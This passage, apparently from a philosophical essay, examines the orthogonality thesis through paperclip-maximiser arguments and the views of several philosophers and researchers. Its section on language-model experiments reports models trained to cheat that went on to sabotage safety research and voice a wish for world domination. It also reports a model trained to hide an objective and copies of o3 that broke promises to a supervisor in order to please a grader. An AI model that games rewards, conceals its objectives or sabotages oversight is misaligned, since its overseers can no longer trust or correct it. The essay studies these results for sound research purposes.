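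Strong internalists can say that a machine that announces that killing is wrong and goes on turning people into paperclips hasn't made a moral judgement, but, as Dung remarks, this is "not comforting". Strong internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict what the machine will do, just as the definition of "bachelor" doesn't predict whether a bachelor will marry.

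To rule out the paperclip maximiser, a critic needs universal internalism, the view that moral truth motivates every mind that understands it. Adelstein's more recent writing gives some reason to doubt this even for humans. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), published under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog, he guesses that people who learned what they ought to do would generally not care if it differed from what they already favoured. He urges AI companies or governments to make sure that AIs have virtues and a desire for philosophical reflection, which would be less urgent if intelligence were sure to supply them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, also distinguish accurate moral views from the motivation to act on them, and think it unlikely that most people will come to have both.

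Universal internalists hold that understanding a moral truth motivates every mind. When humans understand such a truth and are not moved by it, universal internalists could blame weakness of will, which a superintelligence might not share. But this reply narrows their claim to agents with a strong enough will, or to fully rational ones.

### Arguments that no mind could reject

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument, moral or otherwise, would persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event in it. Suppose a transistor in some machine outputs +3 volts when the machine agrees with an argument. Engineers could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is. Whether an argument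 persuades a mind therefore depends on how that mind works.

Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, reasonable at its core, that reads the programmers' code and can reject it. But "the code is the AI", and a machine that reviews its own code does so by whatever standards the code gives it. Trying to remove every assumption from a mind would leave something like a rock rather than a perfectly impartial philosopher.

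*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the same reasoning applies to mathematics and science. Some possible minds reject modus ponens. Others think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again, and they defend a method that always fails on the grounds that it has never worked before. Another mind starts out certain that each ball in an urn has an independent one-in-four chance of being red. After drawing three red balls in a row, it gives the next ball the same chance, and it will never learn anything from the urn.

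Few people conclude from this that logic is a matter of taste. If mathematics can be objective even though some possible minds reject it, morality can be too, so Yudkowsky's argument does not refute moral realism. But the comparison also weakens the argument as a defence of orthogonality, because a machine that rejects modus ponens would probably be a poor planner, like one that believes 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter on the post points out that the arguments for relativity would presumably convince any sufficiently intelligent mind, even though no argument could convince a rock. A critic of orthogonality needs moral arguments that would also convince any sufficiently intelligent mind.

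Another commenter asks whether a paperclip maximiser that draws false conclusions about morality is, to that extent, unintelligent. Someone replies that it knows what is moral and just doesn't care. This suggests putting the little grey man between the machine's moral beliefs and its decisions. There he can leave all its beliefs alone, including the true moral ones, whereas reversing its factual beliefs would damage its planning. Yudkowsky's argument covers this case, since he applies it to decisions and movements as well as beliefs. The little grey man isn't even necessary, because the machine will ignore its moral beliefs if nothing connects them to its choices. A universal internalist has to explain why such a machine would plan badly, or why it would not really understand morality.

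### Two senses of "intelligence"

A critic could define "intelligence" to include having good ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* notes that philosophers sometimes treat "rational" this way, and would call someone irrational for wanting above all to count the world's blades of grass. Economists generally don't judge what people want, only whether they order their wants logically and act accordingly. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a sense closer to the economists' idea of rationality. Using the philosophers' sense would make the orthogonality thesis false by definition, but it would not make a paperclip maximiser any less powerful.

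Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about existential risk from AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The usual argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the first, people imagine something like a human but cleverer, with general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The second holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at serving a given goal. Because the premises are true of different kinds of intelligence, they can't be combined to show that AI poses an existential risk, according to Müller and Cannon.

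They also try using one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they see no reason to believe in orthogonality, because humans reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them and act on the result. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would be so dangerous. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with an army general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may withdraw from a battle to win the war. A chess program that knows nothing beyond the board is no threat to humanity. To become one, it would have to consider the wider situation, as the general does.

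Müller and Cannon consider a vastly improved Go-playing machine. People who warn about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

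A less arbitrary way to draw the line is by whether a thought helps the machine achieve its goal. Thinking about the power supply helps it win at Go, but deciding that something else matters more usually doesn't. Dung distinguishes between being able to reconsider a goal and having a motive to change it. The general in Müller and Cannon's example gives up the battle to win the war, so even her flexibility serves an aim she isn't questioning.

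Häggström also thinks the complaint about the Go machine is ambiguous. It could mean that the machine cannot consider certain thoughts, or that it would not come to believe them. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can. But intelligence makes some beliefs harder to accept because they are false, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. The machine's own utility function counts only victories at Go, so by that measure the killing would have zero utility and the claim is false. If "negative utility" means a loss of pleasure or an increase in suffering, the machine can see that the claim is true and still not care.

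This reply assumes that the machine has a stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal had been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular. If the Tall Order were true, no sufficiently intelligent machine could keep making paperclips as its final goal, and a definition of "final goal" cannot show that such a machine is possible.

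Humans are an awkward case for Dung's reply, because they do seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that a human's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people never revise. That seems doubtful, since hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause. Dung's other suggestion, that humans and AIs may differ in this respect, is more convincing, since the fact that humans can change their goals through reflection doesn't mean that every possible agent must.

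Müller and Cannon also consider rescuing the argument for risk by supposing that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They think this supposition makes the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But the thesis already implies that a brilliant planner could know what is right and not be moved by it, so the supposition looks more like part of the thesis than a replacement for it.

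### Working out what a goal means

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) describes how a machine could arrive at ethics without starting from a belief that motivates it. He points out that "maximise paperclips" is a very incomplete instruction. It doesn't specify whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts even though it couldn't clip any normal paper, or whether an ordinary paperclip still counts when all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been turned into paperclips. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

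It is not obvious that an agent can learn a better final goal. If it changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Yet people do seem to learn what they really want. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, readers think his new goals are better, not just different. One could say that he had always wanted happiness, but that leaves open what happiness is. Petersen proposes that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that fits best with its other goals and its beliefs. Coherence can guide this search without being a goal itself.

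He then extends the search to other agents. A coherent agent expects its future selves to carry on its projects. He thinks someone indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, for example, would be in conflict with himself every week. A software agent can copy itself or build successors, so there may be no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. A shared purpose connects them. He argues that the machine will see that it is connected to its designers in the same way, and will look to their purposes to find out what its own goal is. The designers presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.

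The paperclip maximiser's designer might have been a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. In that case, Petersen argues, the machine will see that she inherited purposes from other people, and that there is no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It will end up looking for a coherent way to combine the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

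Coherence alone does not require this of the machine. It could use its designers' purposes to learn what they meant by "paperclip" and then ignore why they wanted any. People likewise know that natural selection shaped their desires because those desires tended to produce children, and they use contraception without being incoherent. Petersen needs the further premise that the purposes of an agent's makers have some authority over it. Coherence also doesn't settle how much weight to give people whose goals conflict. A machine could resolve a conflict between a torturer and a victim by giving the victim's goals no weight.

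Petersen accepts some of these limits. He cites Gibbard's coherent Caligula against philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who argue that being a consistent agent is enough to make someone ethical. He also concedes that designers might specify a paperclip so exactly, down to the alloy and the range of sizes, that the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

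*A Testable Approach to AI Value Alignment* considers goals that refer to something an agent can discover, such as what is right. It imagines a superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s, learns its makers' values and permits slavery. If its goal had been to do whatever is right, further inquiry might have led it to reject slavery. Its beliefs about what was right would have changed, but its final goal would not. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a machine, and also for one with an exact description of a paperclip and no interest in what is right.

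### Which moral views contradict the thesis

Moral realism is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a machine could know every moral truth and keep making paperclips. Strong internalism is also compatible with the thesis, since internalism concerns only what counts as a moral judgement.

Of the moral views considered here, only universal internalism contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Even if it is true, the machine's moral motivation might be too weak to override its other desires, and Bostrom points out that a brilliant planner might not fully comprehend the moral facts.

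The truth could also lie between orthogonality and a single goal for every superintelligence. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström imagines an agent's final goal as a point that can move through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the goal that true morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be several resting places, some much better for people than others, or no resting place at all.

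Arbital's editors list several ways for a universal internalist, who believes that a real moral truth would move everybody, to respond to the description of a paperclip maximiser. Some only change how people describe the machine, for example by denying that it truly understands goodness even if it can predict everything people will say about goodness. The internalist could also conclude that there are no moral truths, because none would move the machine. That would mean giving up the belief that cruelty is wrong to keep a much less certain theory about motivation.

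The more substantial response is that a machine unmoved by moral truth would have to be worse at something, such as predicting events or making plans. Dung thinks critics of orthogonality need to establish this kind of claim, by showing that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities.

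## Whether goals stay separate from learning, selection and training

The rule for maximising expected utility separates an agent's predictions from its utility function. Someone can use the rule in a proof without thinking that real minds work this way. Neither human brains nor the neural networks in today's AI systems have an obvious separation between beliefs and goals. If the processes that make an agent more intelligent also change its goals, very intelligent agents might end up with only certain kinds of goal, whether or not there is any moral truth for them to discover.

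### Goals in concepts that change

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a view of this kind in 2024. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her alternative, the "obliqueness thesis", is that agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent, but not all the way to the same values. She also holds that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that learning changes and values that it leaves alone. She roughly guesses that the truth lies about 3 degrees from diagonality, though she admits it is unclear what question she is answering with that number.

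Her most concrete argument is about concepts. A utility function scores outcomes, so it needs some account of what an outcome can contain, which AI researchers call an ontology. As an agent learns, its ontology changes, and its old utility function may no longer fit the new one.

A machine might learn about paperclips in an office. At first it models the world as a set of objects, such as desks, people and paperclips, and its utility function counts the paperclips. Then it learns from physics that objects consist of atoms, and later that particles such as electrons are disturbances in fields that fill all of space. Eventually it describes the world only by the values of these fields. Its descriptions no longer include objects, so its utility function has nothing to count.

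The natural fix is a translation, T, that takes a description of the fields and returns the number of paperclips. The machine can then score a state of the fields, s, as U(T(s)), where U is its old utility function. This is easy in principle for the paperclips on a desk, because T only has to identify places where the fields behave like steel wire bent into loops.

But many translations classify every paperclip the machine has ever seen in the same way and differ on other objects. One might count only clips big enough to hold paper, while another also counts microscopic filaments of the same shape. From a tonne of steel, the machine could make about a million one-gram clips, or a million billion filaments weighing a billionth of a gram each. It would build very different factories depending on the translation, and neither the physics nor its original goal determines which one it should use.

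A more exact goal would not remove the problem entirely. The LessWrong Wiki's paperclip maximiser multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts, but this becomes ambiguous once the machine learns about relativity. A paperclip that travels at 87% of the speed of light for ten years, by clocks on Earth, ages only about five years. The machine could use the paperclip's own clock, but its old goal relied on all clocks agreeing. Taylor calls this kind of mismatch between theories a "warp". Finding the translation with the least warping would first require choosing a way to measure it, and she thinks that choice looks more like a preference than a discovery.

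Taylor concludes that an agent's goals correlate with its intelligence because both are connected to its ontology. She adds that paperclips seem a natural thing to care about at around human-level intelligence and become less natural above it.

This weakens the strong form less than it seems to. People still wanted tables after learning that tables are mostly empty space. A machine that understood physical fields would still need the concept of steel to predict steel prices, because no computer could predict a market by modelling the underlying fields. It could keep the concept of a paperclip for similar reasons.

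The strong form also compares a machine that wants paperclips with one that somebody pays to make them. The paid machine would need a translation too, but it could ask its employer whether tiny filaments count. The machine that wants paperclips has no employer to ask or satisfy, so it could settle on any translation that fits its past judgements. Its goal might then not be quite the one it started with. That would count against the claim that agents keep their goals as they learn, but not against the claim that a very intelligent agent could have the later goal.

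Taylor also points out that nobody can calculate expected utility in full in a complicated world. Agents of limited intelligence use shortcuts, and their preferences are often inconsistent. More intelligent agents have a reason to remove these inconsistencies, because others can exploit them, as they could with the agent that pays to swap fruit in circles. So values should become more consistent as intelligence increases. This correlation hardly limits what the values are, though, since a perfectly consistent agent could want paperclips or staples.

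She also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose a machine can dig to the north or to the south, and thinks there is a 25% chance that iron ore lies to the north and a 75% chance that it lies to the south.

| Plan | Paperclips if the ore is north | Paperclips if the ore is south | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig north | 400 | 100 | 0.25 × 400 + 0.75 × 100 = 175 |
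| Dig south | 100 | 180 | 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 180 = 160 |

The machine digs north. A second machine thinks there is a 40% chance that the ore is to the north, but it values paperclips only half as much if that turns out to be true. It scores digging north at 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 and digging south at 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 180 = 128, so it digs north too. Its totals are always 80% of the first machine's, so the two would rank any set of plans the same way. Someone who watched only their choices could not tell which machine was which. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too.

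She regards this as one of her weaker arguments, and it does seem mainly about what an observer can work out. The engineers who built the machines might know which probability each one uses. The second machine also has a very odd utility function, in which the location of some ore affects the worth of every paperclip. But the example is a useful warning about experiments that try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

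Taylor uses the logical inductor as a model of a mind in which goals and learning are mixed. It is an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, so the algorithm's final odds on them depend partly on where it started. In that respect the odds resemble a freely chosen goal. But they also shift as the algorithm finds connections with other statements. If an engineer defined a machine's utility function in terms of such statements, further thought would change the machine's view of what was valuable.

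This shows only that goals and learning can be mixed. To refute the strong form, Taylor would need to show that every efficient design mixes them. She treats her view as a bet, which someone could refute by finding a workable design that keeps the two apart.

The obliqueness thesis is not reassuring about AI. Taylor does not think superintelligent machines would necessarily be good, and she thinks none could share the values humans already have, because concepts such as welfare and freedom would also have to survive the change of ontology. But it still matters which superintelligences people build if they could end up with many different values.

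### What competition would favour

Taylor thinks learning doesn't push values in any single direction, whereas the philosopher Nick Land thinks it pushes them towards more intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* presents Land's view as a claim about the instrumental goals that most agents share, such as acquiring resources and becoming more capable. Land thinks competition leads agents to value these goals for their own sake.

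The essay argues that a paperclip maximiser's goal would put it at a disadvantage. It would have to keep working out how paperclips fit into its understanding of physics, and to refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive. A rival that valued intelligence or influence for its own sake would avoid most of this work. Even a small handicap could matter if the competition lasted long enough. If both agents started with equal resources, and the rival's grew by 3% each round and the paperclip maximiser's by 2%, the rival would have about 130 times as much after 500 rounds. Christiano's estimate that a small handicap would hardly matter was for a single race.

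The usual reply is that the paperclip maximiser could anticipate this, put everything into research and growth for now, and make paperclips later. Competition rewards what agents do, so an agent that becomes cleverer for the sake of paperclips should do as well as one that wants to be clever. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how selection already works on AI agents in use. A customer gives the next job to the copy of a model that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. Neither the customer nor the platform has to know why the agent acted as it did.

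The essay's author accepts that an agent can pursue intelligence as a means to its goals, but doubts that this settles which agents would last, because an agent's motives would also have to hold up under reflection and in situations it had not foreseen. The paperclip maximiser would also have difficulty deciding when to stop growing. As soon as it turned resources into paperclips, it would fall behind a rival that never did. If the competition never ended, it might put off making paperclips for ever. It would then behave exactly like an agent that wanted only intelligence, although its final goal had not changed.

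Competition might also end early if one system got far enough ahead to shut down every rival. Inefficiency would then mean fewer paperclips but would no longer threaten the system's survival. The essay's author calls this "the real crux" and answers that staying in control forever would itself take a great deal of intelligence, since the winner would have to repair itself, police its successors and guard against threats it couldn't fully predict. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the winner would come to value intelligence for its own sake.

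Competition may not favour intelligence, either. One commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful, and suggests that a world where digital copies are easy to make might favour huge numbers of simple agents that change quickly. The author replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This reply is convincing for ants, but less so for simple programs that could copy and alter themselves in seconds.

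Much of the author's evidence comes from human history. Evolution gave people a desire for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and people now satisfy these with chess, rockets and maps of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The author concludes that goals become broader and more abstract when attached to a powerful intelligence. Human history does suggest this, but it is much weaker evidence that goals turn into a desire for intelligence itself. The author's other examples of how far people have departed from what evolution selected for include monasteries and an interest in fictional characters.

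The author names some findings that would count against the argument, for example that systems able to modify themselves naturally protect whatever goals they inherit, or that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence in complex environments.

Even if the selection argument succeeds, it gives people no reason to expect machines to share their values, as its author acknowledges. A machine that used all available matter to make itself cleverer would be as dangerous as one that made paperclips. The argument is also consistent with every version of the orthogonality thesis, just as natural selection explains why Arctic bears are white without making a brown bear of the same size impossible.

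### Values as a way of ignoring things

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence can't work without values. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the unpleasant taste works as a prediction that the berry is poisonous. Heylighen borrows the term "vicarious selector" for such a mechanism, because it eliminates a bad action before natural selection eliminates the animal. Vision similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Evolution shaped knowledge and values together, and Heylighen thinks the two are inseparable in living things.

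Heylighen argues that machines need something similar. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers of 500 words. No machine could examine them all, so it has to ignore nearly everything. Heylighen calls this the frame problem, and thinks living things solve it by having many different values, each of which draws attention to something different. A machine that judged every step by its effect on paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and every other possible obstacle, and would never finish.

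If he is right, Armstrong's restricted version of the thesis is false, because no efficient agent in the real world could have paperclips as its only final goal. But the chess example is evidence against his view. Chess programs aim only to win, and they have beaten the best human players for decades without examining every sequence of moves. They estimate how promising each position is and search mostly from the best ones. Those estimates matter only because they help the program win. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn that rust usually matters to a factory and sunspots usually don't.

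Heylighen objects that shortcuts of this kind tend to work for only one type of problem. That may be a reason to expect a paperclip maximiser to be hard to build, but an agent with many shortcuts need not have many final goals. For example, a company can employ specialists in many fields and judge all of them by profit.

Heylighen also thinks the thesis does not apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text written by people. They pick up human values from the same text from which they learn facts, so they will almost always complete "Killing innocent people is" with a word like "wrong". He says there is zero probability that such a model, if asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production, would propose human flesh as a raw material. Learning from human text may explain why language models usually give decent answers, but this is only how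 one kind of system gets its values, and further training can change them.

### What experiments on language models show

A direct test of the strong form would train similar models equally hard towards different final goals and then compare their abilities. The experiments described here instead measure what models choose or do after particular kinds of training. The results are useful evidence about the goals those methods tend to produce, but a correlation produced by one training method does not refute a claim about which minds are possible. A model's behaviour in a test also doesn't prove that it has a final goal, because it might behave that way out of habit or as a means to something else.

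Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and told the model to choose one. Then they looked for a utility function that would explain its choices, allowing for some randomness:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

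Here μ(x) is the average utility of outcome x, σ²(x) is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A utility function explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. These results fit Taylor's claim that values become more consistent as intelligence increases.

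The larger models' preferences were also more alike. This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis only if "orthogonal" means "uncorrelated". Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences became similar because their developers trained them on much of the same text. If so, equally capable models trained on very different text might have very different preferences. The researchers also changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. So the model could have preferences other than those it had after its original training.

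It is less clear whether these preferences amount to goals. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time. Some of the results also conflict with what models say about themselves. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but according to Mazeika and colleagues, it may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

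Training can make copies of the same model less alike. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model score its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the scores as rewards. All 60 training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced noticeably different characters, including one that claimed human-like feelings, a Communist Party loyalist and one that praised its own answers as "full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the model was far too weak to show whether highly capable models would diverge in the same way.

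Other experiments show that training on a narrow task can change a model's apparent values broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The broader change didn't appear when the people in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

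Anthropic got a similar result when it trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. One possible explanation, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, is that a model trained to cheat also infers what sort of person would cheat and takes on the rest of that person's character. Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI trained a model mostly on ordinary tasks, with a small share of examples that rewarded beneficial traits, and found that its behaviour improved well beyond those examples.

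These results support Taylor's view that goals and learning are hard to separate, at least in language models. They fit less well with Heylighen's optimism, because learning to predict human text can produce villainous characters as well as decent ones. But they aren't evidence that high intelligence favours any particular values. A modest amount of extra training pushed models towards either good or bad behaviour, which is roughly what a supporter of the orthogonality thesis would expect.

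In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model a strange objective. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 quirks of the programs that score models' answers. One supposed quirk was that the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks, and it also exploited the other five. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three discovered the objective.

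The model used quirks it had never practised, so it seems to have learned something more general than 47 habits. It comes close to passing Armstrong's test for having a goal, because it pursued high scores in situations that called for different actions. This is some evidence for the version of the thesis that concerns AIs people can build, though only for one goal and one moderately capable model. The result also suggests that developers can instil a peculiar objective on purpose, but it doesn't show whether they can reliably instil a good one.

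Models can also learn to aim for high scores without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that aims to do the task well will usually behave the same as one that aims for a high score, because a good grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a choice between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

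They applied this method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

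The late copy therefore depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Training may simply have made the model more sensitive to anything it read in the documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues used coding tests in which the documents described a disagreement about style. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its tendency to follow one of two other authorities over the other stayed flat or changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

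The design partly avoids the problem of the two machines looking for ore. Each choice depends on beliefs and values together, but the researchers changed a belief directly and saw the behaviour change with it. They still can't say whether pleasing the grader is a final goal. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid having its goals changed. Højmark and colleagues count both as "reward-seeking" because they lead to the same behaviour whenever a grader is present.

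The effect may also depend on the model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find it when using the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. So the o3 result is evidence about what one kind of training can do, and perhaps often does, but not about which goals every intelligent system must develop.

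Researchers have started to study why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on different models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to please the grader. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one of them earns a reward in about 1% of training, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can help with all 100.

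*Physics of RL* describes a simple model with the same result. Even if a system is very unlikely to think about its reward at first, enough variety in training can make such thinking dominant. But training can strengthen only what the system tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motives as well as actions, so two systems trained with the same grader might still end up wanting different things.

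Unlike the competition that Land has in mind, this kind of selection favours whatever earns a high score, which might or might not include a desire to become more intelligent. It could also make a true paperclip maximiser difficult to produce by reinforcement learning, since a company that rewarded a system for making paperclips might get one that cared only about the grader's count. That would be a limitation of the company's method and would not show that such a mind is impossible.

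## Why the paperclip maximiser's valuing gives others no reason to adopt its goal

People often treat their own valuing as a reason. A woman who spends every weekend restoring an old boat may explain it by saying only that she loves it, and most people would accept that. A paperclip maximiser could give the same answer about paperclips. If her love makes the boat worth restoring, the machine's devotion seems to make paperclips worth producing. Anyone who accepts her answer but not the machine's needs to explain the difference, and can't do so by saying that people don't care about paperclips, since the machine is just as indifferent to boats.

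This objection relies only on consistency, so its force depends on which principle people would have to apply consistently. If the principle is that valuing something gives whoever values it a reason to pursue it, then the machine has a reason to make paperclips, and anyone can accept that without wanting any. A stronger principle, that valuing something gives everyone a reason to value it, would give everyone a reason to want paperclips, but hardly anybody accepts it even for boats. The woman's neighbours may agree that she has good reason to spend Saturday sanding the hull, even if they don't care whether the boat ever floats.

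### Four ways the machine's values might count

The neighbours might still lend her a sander, and her love of the boat would be part of the reason. Someone who says that the machine's values ought to count could likewise be asking people to do any of four things:

- adopt its goal, so that they too want paperclips for their own sake
- give some weight to the machine's getting what it wants, and so make a few paperclips on its behalf
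- bargain with it, for example by making paperclips in return for something they want
- take its devotion as evidence that paperclips have some merit they have overlooked.

Adopting the machine's goal is different from making paperclips for other reasons. If the machine no longer existed but one of its factories could still run, people who had made paperclips for the machine's sake, or for payment, would have no reason to switch the factory on. People who had adopted the goal would want the factory running just as much as before. So would people who had discovered some merit in paperclips, but their reason would be that merit, and they would have had it even if nobody had built the machine.

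The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that decent people give other agents' preferences some weight. They would not kill aliens with strange values, and would help them when it was easy, but they need not adopt the aliens' preferences as their own. He imagines a liberal society that includes a sect of kind, law-abiding people who want to spend most of their money on making paperclips. A neighbour could leave them in peace, as she would a stamp collector, and remain indifferent to paperclips.

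The objection is much more plausible as an argument for giving the machine consideration than as an argument for adopting its goal. Whether the machine deserves consideration for its own sake, offers grounds for a bargain, or provides evidence about what is good are separate questions. Answering yes to any of them would not show that the machine's valuing gives anyone else a reason to adopt its goal.

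### An argument by cases

On the two main views of where reasons come from, the machine's valuing gives other people no reason to adopt its goal.

According to subjectivism, an agent's reasons depend on that agent's own desires. The machine's desire for paperclips therefore gives a baker who doesn't want them no reason to make them.

On some versions of the view, an agent's reasons depend on what he would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. These versions make it slightly easier for someone else to have a reason to make paperclips or help the machine. A very suggestible baker might end up wanting paperclips after this process. He would then have a reason to make them, but only because he is so suggestible, and a less suggestible baker would have none. A kind baker might end up wanting the machine to get its way, which would give him a reason to help it. Neither case supports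 the general claim that the machine's valuing gives other people a reason to share its goal.

Subjectivists also have trouble explaining why anyone should acquire a new final goal, and Parfit thought their theories could not explain it. One apparent exception is a desire that would be useful to have. If a gunman with a mind-reading device threatened to shoot anyone who didn't sincerely want paperclips, the baker would have a very good reason to acquire that desire, perhaps through hypnosis. But that reason comes from the threat and the baker's wish to stay alive, and it would be just as good if the gunman had demanded a desire for staples instead.

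On Parfit's objectivist view, "no reasons are provided by desires", so whether someone has a reason to care about paperclips depends on what paperclips are like. They hold sheets of paper together, which is a reason to want some of them as long as there is paper. A machine's desire for a trillion more doesn't make paperclips more useful, so it gives no one a further reason to want them.

Parfit allowed that some reasons depend on desires without coming from them. Fulfilling a desire may bring pleasure, for example, and leaving it unfulfilled may be distressing or distracting. If the paperclip maximiser could suffer, its distress at an idle factory might give people a reason to relieve that distress. But they could do so without making paperclips, perhaps by changing its software to calm it. Someone who wanted paperclips for their own sake would not consider that as good as making them.

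Matters of taste give critics of objectivism a good counterexample. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel argues that views like Parfit's give no persuasive account of reasons based on taste. Suppose one customer in an ice cream shop likes pistachio and another likes lemon. Each has a reason to order the flavour they like, though the ice cream is the same for both, so the difference in their reasons seems to come from the customers. An objectivist can say that it comes from the pleasure each would get, but Sobel could reply that enjoying a taste is partly a matter of wanting it to continue. Even if he is right, the first customer's liking for pistachio gives the second no reason to start liking it. The best evidence that desires provide reasons is evidence that people's own desires give those people reasons.

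If there are no normative reasons, as some philosophers believe, the machine's valuing can't provide one. Kantian arguments, which start from what it is to be an agent, don't fit neatly into either case and need a separate answer.

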